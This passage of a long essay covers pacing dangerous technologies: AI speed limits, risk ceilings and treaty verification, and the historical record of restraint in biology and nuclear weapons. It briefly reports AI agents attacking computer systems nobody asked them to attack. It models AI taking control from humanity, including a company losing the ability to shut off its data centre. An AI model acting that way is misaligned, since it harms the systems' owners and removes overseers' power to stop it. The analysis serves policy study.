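Funders can reduce the risk of catastrophe without perfect foresight. Suppose they face the ten-year gap from the earlier example, and shorten it by eight years if they label a technology correctly but lengthen it by eight years if they get it wrong. The chance of catastrophe is 9.5% if they do nothing, 2% if they are right and 16.5% if they are wrong, so they reduce the risk on average if they are right about half the time. A much higher standard should apply to any project that might create a danger nobody else would have created. Nielsen recommends regular reassessment by independent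 evaluators, and wonders whether prediction markets could help.

### Dangers without a protection

Changing the order of inventions helps most if protection will eventually exist. Bostrom considers a vulnerability closed once people can afford to keep the damage within acceptable limits. If no protective technology is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently. If a dangerous technology carried a 1% annual risk of catastrophe and there were no protection, delaying it by twenty years would lower the chance of catastrophe over the next century from 63% to 55%, but the cumulative risk would keep growing afterwards.

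Protection also has to work against every serious danger, which is why *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology. With five separate dangers and a 90% chance of an adequate defence against each, the chance of being safe from all five would be only 59%. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly warns that dealing with a list of isolated threats may not protect a country when AI is changing the whole technical environment in which threats arise.

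Proponents can answer that the principle was never only about defence. The revised abstract by Sandbrink and colleagues allows for halting a risk-increasing technology as well as delaying it, and describes the approach as one of several perspectives. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), a peer-reviewed version, keeps the option of a halt. For a weapon with no defence, using that option means accepting the case for prohibition, along with the problems of enforcing it.

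Some protections are not technologies. In 2002 Bostrom also recommended peace, international cooperation and traditions that help democracies prosper, because he thought they would be useful in almost any future. There is still no reliable defense against a large nuclear attack. Sandberg attributes the limited spread of nuclear weapons partly to the difficulty of obtaining the materials, but mainly to political pressure.

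## The case for controlling the pace

Protective technology takes time to develop, and a dangerous technology may arrive before the protection against it is ready. One response is to let the dangerous technology advance only as fast as people learn to handle it. Supporters expect the technology to come, and mostly want it to, so they reject a long ban. They prefer limits that loosen when the evidence is reassuring and tighten when it is alarming. This approach doesn't require people to settle in advance how dangerous the technology is, but they do have to gather and judge evidence while development continues.

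### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo distinguish two ways of learning about a new technology. People learn by doing when they use it on a larger scale and see what happens. They learn by waiting when information arrives with time alone, such as when a side effect takes years to appear. Learning by doing risks spreading a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw, while waiting delays the benefits.

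An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and its full use would produce a benefit of 100 if it is safe or a harm of 300 if it is dangerous. Nobody can reverse its use, and a year's delay makes both the benefit and the harm count for 5% less. A trial at a tenth of full scale produces a tenth of the benefit or harm, and shows within a year whether the technology is safe. The table gives the average value of each option.

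| Course | If time alone reveals the danger | If only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Full use at once | 20 | 20 |
| No use for a year, then decide | 76 | 19 |
| Trial for a year, then decide | 70 | 70 |

Waiting is best if time alone reveals the danger. If only use reveals it, a year of waiting teaches nothing, and a small trial is much better. This assumes that the trial does only a little harm. If the trial could do the full 300 of harm, it would be worth only 16, so learning by doing is a poor way to find out about a possible existential catastrophe.

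Earlier economic models of regulation usually included only one kind of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) as a model of learning by waiting. In such a model, society forgoes some benefits by restraining a technology but learns just as much, because the information arrives whether or not anyone uses it. When people also learn by doing, holding use near zero slows learning, so small early steps look better.

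### Adaptive speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo imagine a regulator and a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it down later. The company either keeps too large a share of the gains or suffers too little of the harm, so it is more willing than society to take risks. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't. The regulator can use taxes, fixed caps or any other rule based on what the company has done so far.

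An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the scale of the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as information comes in. If ℓ is the scale the company chooses in period t and L is the cap for that period, the company pays

0 if ℓ ≤ L, and an unlimited penalty if ℓ > L

The regulator sets the caps by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. In the example above, where only use reveals the danger, the cap would be a tenth of full scale in the first year. In the second year it would rise to full scale if the trial went well and stay at a tenth if it went badly.

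Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, across everything the company might know and all the differences they consider between its interests and society's. No rule can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by running the technology itself, because the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't. The speed limit always achieves at least that much. A company that expands as fast as the rule allows carries out the regulator's own plan. A company that goes slower must be worried about what it may learn, and if a risk-loving company thinks caution is worthwhile, society benefits from it too.

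They also prove that, when the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule offering this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. This matters because companies can exploit a regulator who may change course. If a company expected its behaviour this year to affect next year's tax, it might expand or stop just to get a better deal.

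The guarantee concerns the worst case, so another rule might do better on average. A company with private proof that its technology is safe would still have to wait. The argument also fails if a company holds back for some other reason, such as protecting sales of an older product. And the regulator must be able to observe the scale of the technology, enforce the cap and revise it in time. Few regulators have ever had to revise their rules as fast as AI has advanced. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

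### Proposals to pace AI

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to *How to pace the US frontier*. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, published that document a week after the letter, with four options for the United States.

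| Option | Example | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause in improving the best models | All computing power serves customers | That nobody is training better models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its chips |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models help with research |
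| Risk ceiling | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

The project would begin with the pause as a stopgap, then use either the second or the third option, and adopt the risk ceiling once competent assessors were ready. It would make companies publish their safety research because outsiders can't easily tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. A company that used computing power meant for safety research to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its rivals. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

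The AI Futures Project prefers a risk ceiling in principle because it rewards whatever reduces danger. A company could meet the ceiling by using a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. Fixed shares of computing power also cause most of their delay early on, when models are weaker. The project would rather have the extra time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with safety.

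In the project's worked example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually every mental task. There is a 75% chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity during that period. Limiting the risk to 1% per month would reduce the chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project admits that 1% per month is an enormous risk by ordinary standards. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

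The AI Futures Project's longer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, relies on a treaty between the United States and China. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes it, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited facilities.

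In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which speeds up progress. The second is an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that more capable agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within a year.

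Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from models that weak. He believes they can learn a great deal from present models, and that "an extra year or two" spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms, developers had to learn by doing before they could learn much by waiting. Sam Altman, head of the rival company OpenAI, agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

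In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that requires risk assessments, independent tests and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next one for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Regulators would also block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei doesn't say what those levels should be. He calls a halt or a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

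Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* takes the gap between that and 60 to 90 days as a sign of the competitive pressure on AI companies. Anthropic has also delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks. A company that slows down alone bears the whole cost in lost business, while everyone shares the benefit, so it is not surprising that voluntary limits are milder than the ones the same companies want in law.

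### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Governments that pace AI want to limit both the danger and the delay, so that a rival does not overtake them. Gan asks when a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling, which is a legal limit on the hazard rate, and a deadline, which requires each advance to arrive no more than a year later than it would have at full speed.

Gan's hazard rate depends on the present model, the speed of progress and the stock of safety knowledge:

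hazard rate = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of the most advanced model, k is the step hazard per unit of progress, v is the speed of progress and S is safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. The safety knowledge researchers gain from one model also lowers the hazard from later models.

Most of the numbers come from the AI Futures Project's example. The ceiling on the hazard is 4.9% a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 282% a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. That hazard is about 57 times the industry ceiling, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times before the final model arrives.

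If a lab devotes all its computing power to safety, it halves the hazard every 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings take 17.2 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30 months in all. In general, if c is the ceiling and a is the productivity of safety research relative to Gan's assumption, the least time needed is

T = ln(h / c) / (0.236 × a)

where 0.236 is the most safety knowledge a lab can gain in a month when a is 1. Setting T to 30 months gives a = 0.57. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises, since even a lab that did nothing but safety research would run out of time.

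The table applies this formula to other ceilings and deadlines. Each entry is the lowest productivity, relative to Gan's assumption, at which both promises could hold.

| Ceiling for the whole industry | At most 6 months late | At most 12 months late | At most 24 months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8% a month | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 4.9% a month | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 2.5% a month | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
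| 0.5% a month | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Halving the permitted hazard adds only 2.9 months of research, the time needed for one more halving. Research that is half as productive adds far more time, doubling the total from 17.2 months to 34.4. No amount of research could meet a ceiling below about 0.24% a month, because the first model in the scenario already exceeds it.

A real policy needs safety research to be more productive than the minimum, because the lab must also develop AI. In Gan's main policy, the lab spends a year doing only safety research and then follows the original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months, so after that year the lab has four times as much. It can then match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan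 assumes. For values between 57% and 69%, Gan does not know whether any policy would work.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it works | Chance of catastrophe | Loss to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | (breaks the ceiling) | 75% | none |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 8%, or 2% if productivity is 1 | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then spare computing power shared with customers | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

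The loss to customers is the value of the AI services they would have received at full speed. Under the second policy, they get nothing for 30 months. The five-year loss is only 13% because services are worth much more after the most capable models arrive. A regulator who could show that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes could choose the third policy, under which customers would lose about a third as much.

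A monthly ceiling alone provides less protection than it seems to. A lab that ran a 4.9% risk every month for 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's policies do much better only because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on cumulative risk would address the danger more directly.

The AI Futures Project's simpler options, which fix shares of computing power by law, have the opposite weakness. A regulator knows how long development will take but not how dangerous it will be. If safety research were useless, the minimum shares that Gan tests would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer with each dangerous model. The rule requiring older models for research would raise it by 16.8 points. Under a risk ceiling, weak research leads to delay instead. The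 delay is 12 months if research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive, by which time a rival would probably have taken the lead.

### Overhang

Overhang is the build-up of inputs, such as computing power, during a pause, which allows faster progress afterwards. If factories keep making chips while AI development stops, companies will resume with far more computing power than they had before. The AI Futures Project warns that this could lead to extremely rapid progress if an international agreement collapsed. Plan A therefore includes a mechanism that the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

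In Gan's scenario, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. After a year's pause a lab has four times the computing power, so at first it advances twice as fast as it would have without the pause. This halves the state risk at each level of capability. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the step risk stays the same if the step hazard is proportional to speed, and doubles if the hazard rises with the square of speed. If the two risks were equal before, their total would fall by a quarter in the first case and rise by a quarter in the second.

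Gan calculates the proportional case assuming that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative risk while the lab waits, but the faster progress afterwards removes 0.201, so the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. This is a strange argument for a pause, because the whole benefit comes from the faster progress that critics of pauses fear.

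The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8. The lab would then be holding a much more dangerous model during the pause, while the faster progress afterwards would reduce the risk by only about as much as it would after an earlier pause. Even if safety research works and continues at its usual level while computing power stays fixed, a pause that began after about month 16 would add more danger than it removed.

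Early pauses are much more valuable if researchers use them well. If a lab moves its research computing power into safety for the first 12 months and then follows the original path at the original speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive. Bostrom's advice to pause briefly just before launch rests on the same idea. If productivity triples over the period and early knowledge loses half its value, the best pause begins in month 9.2 and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. But a regulator with a monthly ceiling can't wait indefinitely, because a lab at full speed breaks the ceiling in month 13.

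Overhang is mainly a reason to keep some limits after a pause ends. If all the limits end at once, the lab can use its extra chips to speed up development. If a rule still holds the lab to its original pace, those chips can serve customers or support safety research, as they do in Gan's main policy.

### How long rivals can pause

The deadline in these models stands for a foreign rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Much of China's progress comes from learning from American models and methods, and China would have less and less to copy once American development stopped.

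Gan models this by assuming that copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Write u for the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace until then and its own research continues at a steady speed,

catch-up time / original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

A follower that gets four-fifths of its progress from copying has u = 4, so it takes about twice as long as the original lead to catch up. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind, and a one-sided pause can last at most 12 months. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies have weak security, so even if the United States moved at full speed, China might obtain the most dangerous models soon after it did.

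A pause by both countries preserves the gap between them and can last longer than a pause by the leader alone. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 29% if only the leader pauses for a year. If both pause, it is 27% with a 12-month pause, 7% with 24 months and 2.3% with 36. But these figures assume that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other country's AI. If the second country carries on, the risk is 79% even with a 24-month mutual pause.

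The agreement must also deter cheating. In Gan's example, a race is worth 1 to each country, a mutual pause is worth 2.5, and a secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it. If the other country discovers the advance in time, both return to the race. A country therefore expects to gain by cheating unless the chance of discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1), or about 32%.

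Inspectors have to discover a secret programme before it catches up with the leader. They have 12 months if it starts when the pause does. Computing power keeps growing, so a programme that starts later advances faster, which leaves inspectors 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 if it starts after two. With less time, they need more intensive monitoring, which costs more, to keep the chance of discovery at 32%. Once they have less than 6.9 months, monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains from the agreement. This happens in month 18.9, even though neither country has cheated and the visible gap between them has not changed.

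| Conditions | Last month in which both countries would keep a 36-month pause |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Countries start equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

None of these comes close to the five-year pause in Plan A. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the durations in months are not predictions. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since it follows from the growth of computing power. A treaty that also froze each country's stock of AI chips would stop the time for discovery from shrinking, but inspectors would then have to find hidden chips as well as hidden research.

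A country must also be willing to resume the race if it catches the other cheating. Using the scenario's own estimates of risk, Gan finds that a new race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate the cheating. The threat to resume racing becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. People who think AI is very dangerous have more reason to want a treaty, but may therefore find it harder to make a credible threat.

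The rivalry also changes which domestic rule is best. The risk ceiling that Gan tests lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% when there is no foreign rival, but raises the global chance from 80% to 97% when a rival is racing. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, which lets a follower with weaker safety research catch up and have a highly capable system too. Minimum shares spread the delay more evenly. If the leader uses 5% of its computing power for capabilities and 25% for safety, the global risk falls to 41%. The ceiling, the AI Futures Project's favourite option, could therefore be the worst of the four for a country that acts alone, at least if the follower is as careless as Gan assumes.

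### Measuring safety research and risk

All these results depend on how much danger a month of safety research removes, and nobody has measured that. Gan assumes that a month at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan derives this figure from the AI Futures Project's judgement that good regulation would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, treating that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause.

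A slightly more pessimistic estimate would reverse the main result. If good regulation would cut the risk only to 60%, then by the same method a month of research would remove about 3.6% of later hazard. A lab would need at least 31 months to meet the same ceiling, more than the 30 available. Gan accepts that the scenario's numbers are judgements, and offers the formulas as a way to see what follows from them.

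It is also uncertain whether knowledge about one model protects people from the next. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models improve, Gan's main policy fails even at the assumed productivity. Amodei may well be right that researchers learn far more from today's models than they did from those of 2023, but we would still not know how much danger those lessons remove. Better measurements would be valuable even if the results were discouraging, because a regulator could then knowingly choose a longer deadline or a looser ceiling instead of promising something no lab could deliver.

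Assessors may also be unable to tell whether a lab is under the ceiling. Experience is little help, because even with a hazard of exactly 4.9% a month, there would be a 55% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe. Assessors would have to predict the risk from tests and their knowledge of a company's methods. If they underestimated it by a factor of ten, a lab that seemed just within the ceiling would have a 39% chance of causing a catastrophe in a single month. Removing the extra hazard would take almost ten months of nothing but safety research.

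A risk ceiling would require numerical estimates of risk, but the AI Futures Project notes that a risk report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave none. In November 2026, according to Reuters, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. An assessor would still have to judge how much danger the extra speed adds. The AI Futures Project also admits that it is hard to define the event whose probability assessors would estimate, because an AI takeover would probably happen in many steps. If assessors counted only a late step, such as a billion deaths, governments might have lost the power to intervene long before. An early step, such as a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's own data centre, would be more useful but harder to agree on.

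The people who make the estimates would also be under pressure. Companies would argue that their models were safe, and a government could use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that any requirement could be written to stop a determined company from gaming it. He adds that companies have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

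Waiting periods and minimum shares of computing power avoid some of these difficulties, because auditors can check them without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. They are a sensible place to start while assessors improve their methods. But they would stay the same even if the evidence of danger grew, unless regulators had the authority to tighten them and acted quickly enough.

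## Whether restraint holds: the record

A speed limit or a ban on a technology helps only if people obey it. Critics such as Max More predicted that careful countries would give up a dangerous technology while careless ones carried on. Since the 1960s, scientists and governments have tried to hold back several dangerous lines of work, with more varied results than either side tends to suggest.

| What people restrained | Who could gain by breaking the rule | Check on compliance | Result |
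|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, from 1968 | Countries with dangerous rivals | Inspections, intelligence, sanctions, force | Most programmes stopped, but several countries got the bomb |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | Any military that kept them in secret | Almost none | Most countries complied, while the Soviet Union built a huge secret programme |
| Recombinant DNA experiments, from 1974 | Scientists racing for a discovery, later companies | Grant conditions, local safety committees | A short delay, then growth under rules |
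| Research that makes pathogens more dangerous, 2014–2017 and since 2025 | Laboratories that depend on grants | Researchers' own reports, with audits planned | Some projects stopped or changed, with disputes over which ones counted |
| Heritable human genome editing, from 2015 | Scientists seeking fame, fertility businesses | Ethics committees, national laws | One known breach |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Hardly anyone so far | Funders' refusals, peer pressure | No known attempt under way |

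### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The group worried that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976. Scher and colleagues point out that the guidelines prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA that contained toxin genes.

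As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere kept to the moratorium. The guidelines were harder to keep to, because several laboratories were racing to clone the gene for insulin. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results. Rivals from Harvard took their work on the human gene to a high-security British military laboratory because they had no suitable one at home. The start-up Genentech won the race in 1978 with synthetic genes, which were subject to looser rules. The rules changed how and where people worked, but they hardly slowed the field.

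NIH loosened the guidelines over the following years as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safe. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes red tape for low-risk research.

Asilomar is the favourite example of people who believe scientists can restrain themselves, and it is good evidence that they can pause research briefly. But the full moratorium lasted only seven months, and everyone involved expected the research to resume. Biologists also had a selfish reason to be careful, since an accident could have led politicians to impose much harsher rules.

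### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it gives nobody the power to inspect a suspected site. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three sponsors. In 1973, a year after signing it, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation, to develop the weapons in secret. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but had no proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme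 in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In fact, the United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969. A country that can't check on its rival may cheat out of fear as well as ambition, and inspections might have removed that excuse.

The treaty had some success. Nearly every country has joined, hardly any government openly defends these weapons, and armies have scarcely used them in war since. But it left the most dangerous work to a secretive government with poor safety standards, much as More and Kurzweil would have predicted. Most members gave up little by disarming, because they had other weapons and doubted that germs were much use on a battlefield, but the treaty failed to restrain a government that thought they were useful.

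### Nuclear weapons

The first proposal to control nuclear weapons, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. Countries would have surrendered nuclear technology to an international body with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union, which had none, refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what scholars have learned from this history, cites the argument that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. It also reports the view that even failed radical proposals widen the range of policies people will consider.

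The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. It offered the others help with nuclear power and required them to let inspectors account for their nuclear material. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy had feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects examples of technologies that people could have pursued but delayed or gave up. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he finds that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Only ten countries have built a bomb, so roughly 70% of the programmes ended without one. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its weapons.

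Nuclear restraint is the most impressive case in the record because the temptation to build a bomb was so strong. Outside powers reduced that temptation. The United States protected allies such as South Korea and Taiwan, and made clear that building a bomb would put that protection at risk. It also helped that making the material for a bomb takes large plants and rare equipment, which inspectors and spies have a chance of finding.

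Even so, determined governments acquired nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Using force to stop weapons programmes has had mixed results. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq moved to a larger secret programme. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout but uncovered the secret programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

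Whether a 70% success rate is good enough depends on the technology. Each additional nuclear power adds to the danger of war, so every abandoned programme makes the world safer. If a single builder could destroy humanity, none of the ten failures would be acceptable.

### Heritable genome editing

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on human gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies with edited genes until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child with edited genes was born later.

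The Chinese court that tried He Jiankui found that he had forged ethics documents. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans, and some had objected in private, but none raised a public alarm. Although he seems to have expected fame, colleagues around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 the court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

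The norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos arguably grew stronger after He Jiankui broke it. A Russian biologist who said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for patients did not go ahead, and through 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed another birth. But attitudes may be shifting. In 2025 at least two American start-ups announced plans for research on editing embryos, which gives investors a stake in loosening the rules.

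He Jiankui's experiment is a real example of the unilateralist's curse, because one scientist went ahead while thousands held back. The harm fell on three children and their families, and other scientists had time to react. But if the first breach caused a catastrophe, punishing the person responsible would not remedy it.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Scientists use it to predict how viruses may evolve and to prepare vaccines. In 2012 two groups reported that they had enabled the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. The outcry led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*).

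On October 17, 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* says the pause covered projects that "reasonably may be anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them. According to the US health department, HHS, NIH initially identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and asked the scientists in charge to assess whether it did.

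The wording required people to predict the result of an experiment before anyone had done it. In May 2016 NIH told EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, that part of its grant appeared to fall under the pause. Judicial Watch (2022), a conservative legal group, published the letter. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes how an informal committee of NIH scientists advised on such cases and the agency decided that the experiments were not covered. Some of the hybrid viruses in the experiments later proved more infectious and more harmful in mice with certain human genes. Officials and critics still dispute whether the work should have fallen under the pause. That dispute is separate from the question of where covid-19 came from.

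NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new system for reviewing proposals replaced it. According to HHS, the reviewers have considered only four projects since then. Two had been under way when the pause began, and NIH had redirected their money to other work within the same grants. A funding pause can therefore stop particular experiments without costing the scientists their income, which makes it easier to obey. But critics take the low number of projects as a sign that most risky work never reached the reviewers.

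In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced lists of particular pathogens with a broad definition based on what an experiment might produce, and banned federal funding for any work that meets that definition. It also banned federal funding for life sciences research in countries the government considers a concern.

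Enforcement is much stricter on paper. Scientists must declare in writing whether their work might qualify, and a review body may audit up to 25% of the denials each year. Violators can lose their current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. If auditors checked a quarter of the denials and caught every false one they checked, a dishonest scientist would gain on average only if the experiment was worth more than a third of the funding at stake. Few experiments are worth that much to a laboratory that depends on federal grants. But auditors may well miss some false denials, and honest scientists may disagree about the definition.

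The policy's biggest gap is privately funded research. An institution that takes no federal funds is only "strongly encouraged" to comply, and the policy says that a ban on all such research would need new legislation. NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA had the same gap fifty years ago. The policy also cannot stop a foreign laboratory that funds its own work.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the new U.S. policy's broad definitions will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter controls, but he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy might be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to put it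 into practice, so it is too early to say who is right.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Mirror life, which nobody has made, would be built entirely from their mirror images. The fear is that mirror bacteria could escape a laboratory and spread unchecked, because immune systems and natural predators might not recognise them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists don't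 believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

Mirror life is an unusually easy technology to give up. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) estimates that the ability to create it is at least a decade away and would require large investments. It finds few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs, but chemists could probably produce enough of them without living mirror bacteria. A ban on the organisms would therefore still allow most of the useful research.

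Restraint has spread quickly. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that a UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have refused to fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms. The July 2026 US policy counts creating them as dangerous research, so federal agencies may not fund it either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests a code of conduct and voluntary commitments as a step towards national or international regulation. Also in July 2026, the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to keep anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, according to the Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news).

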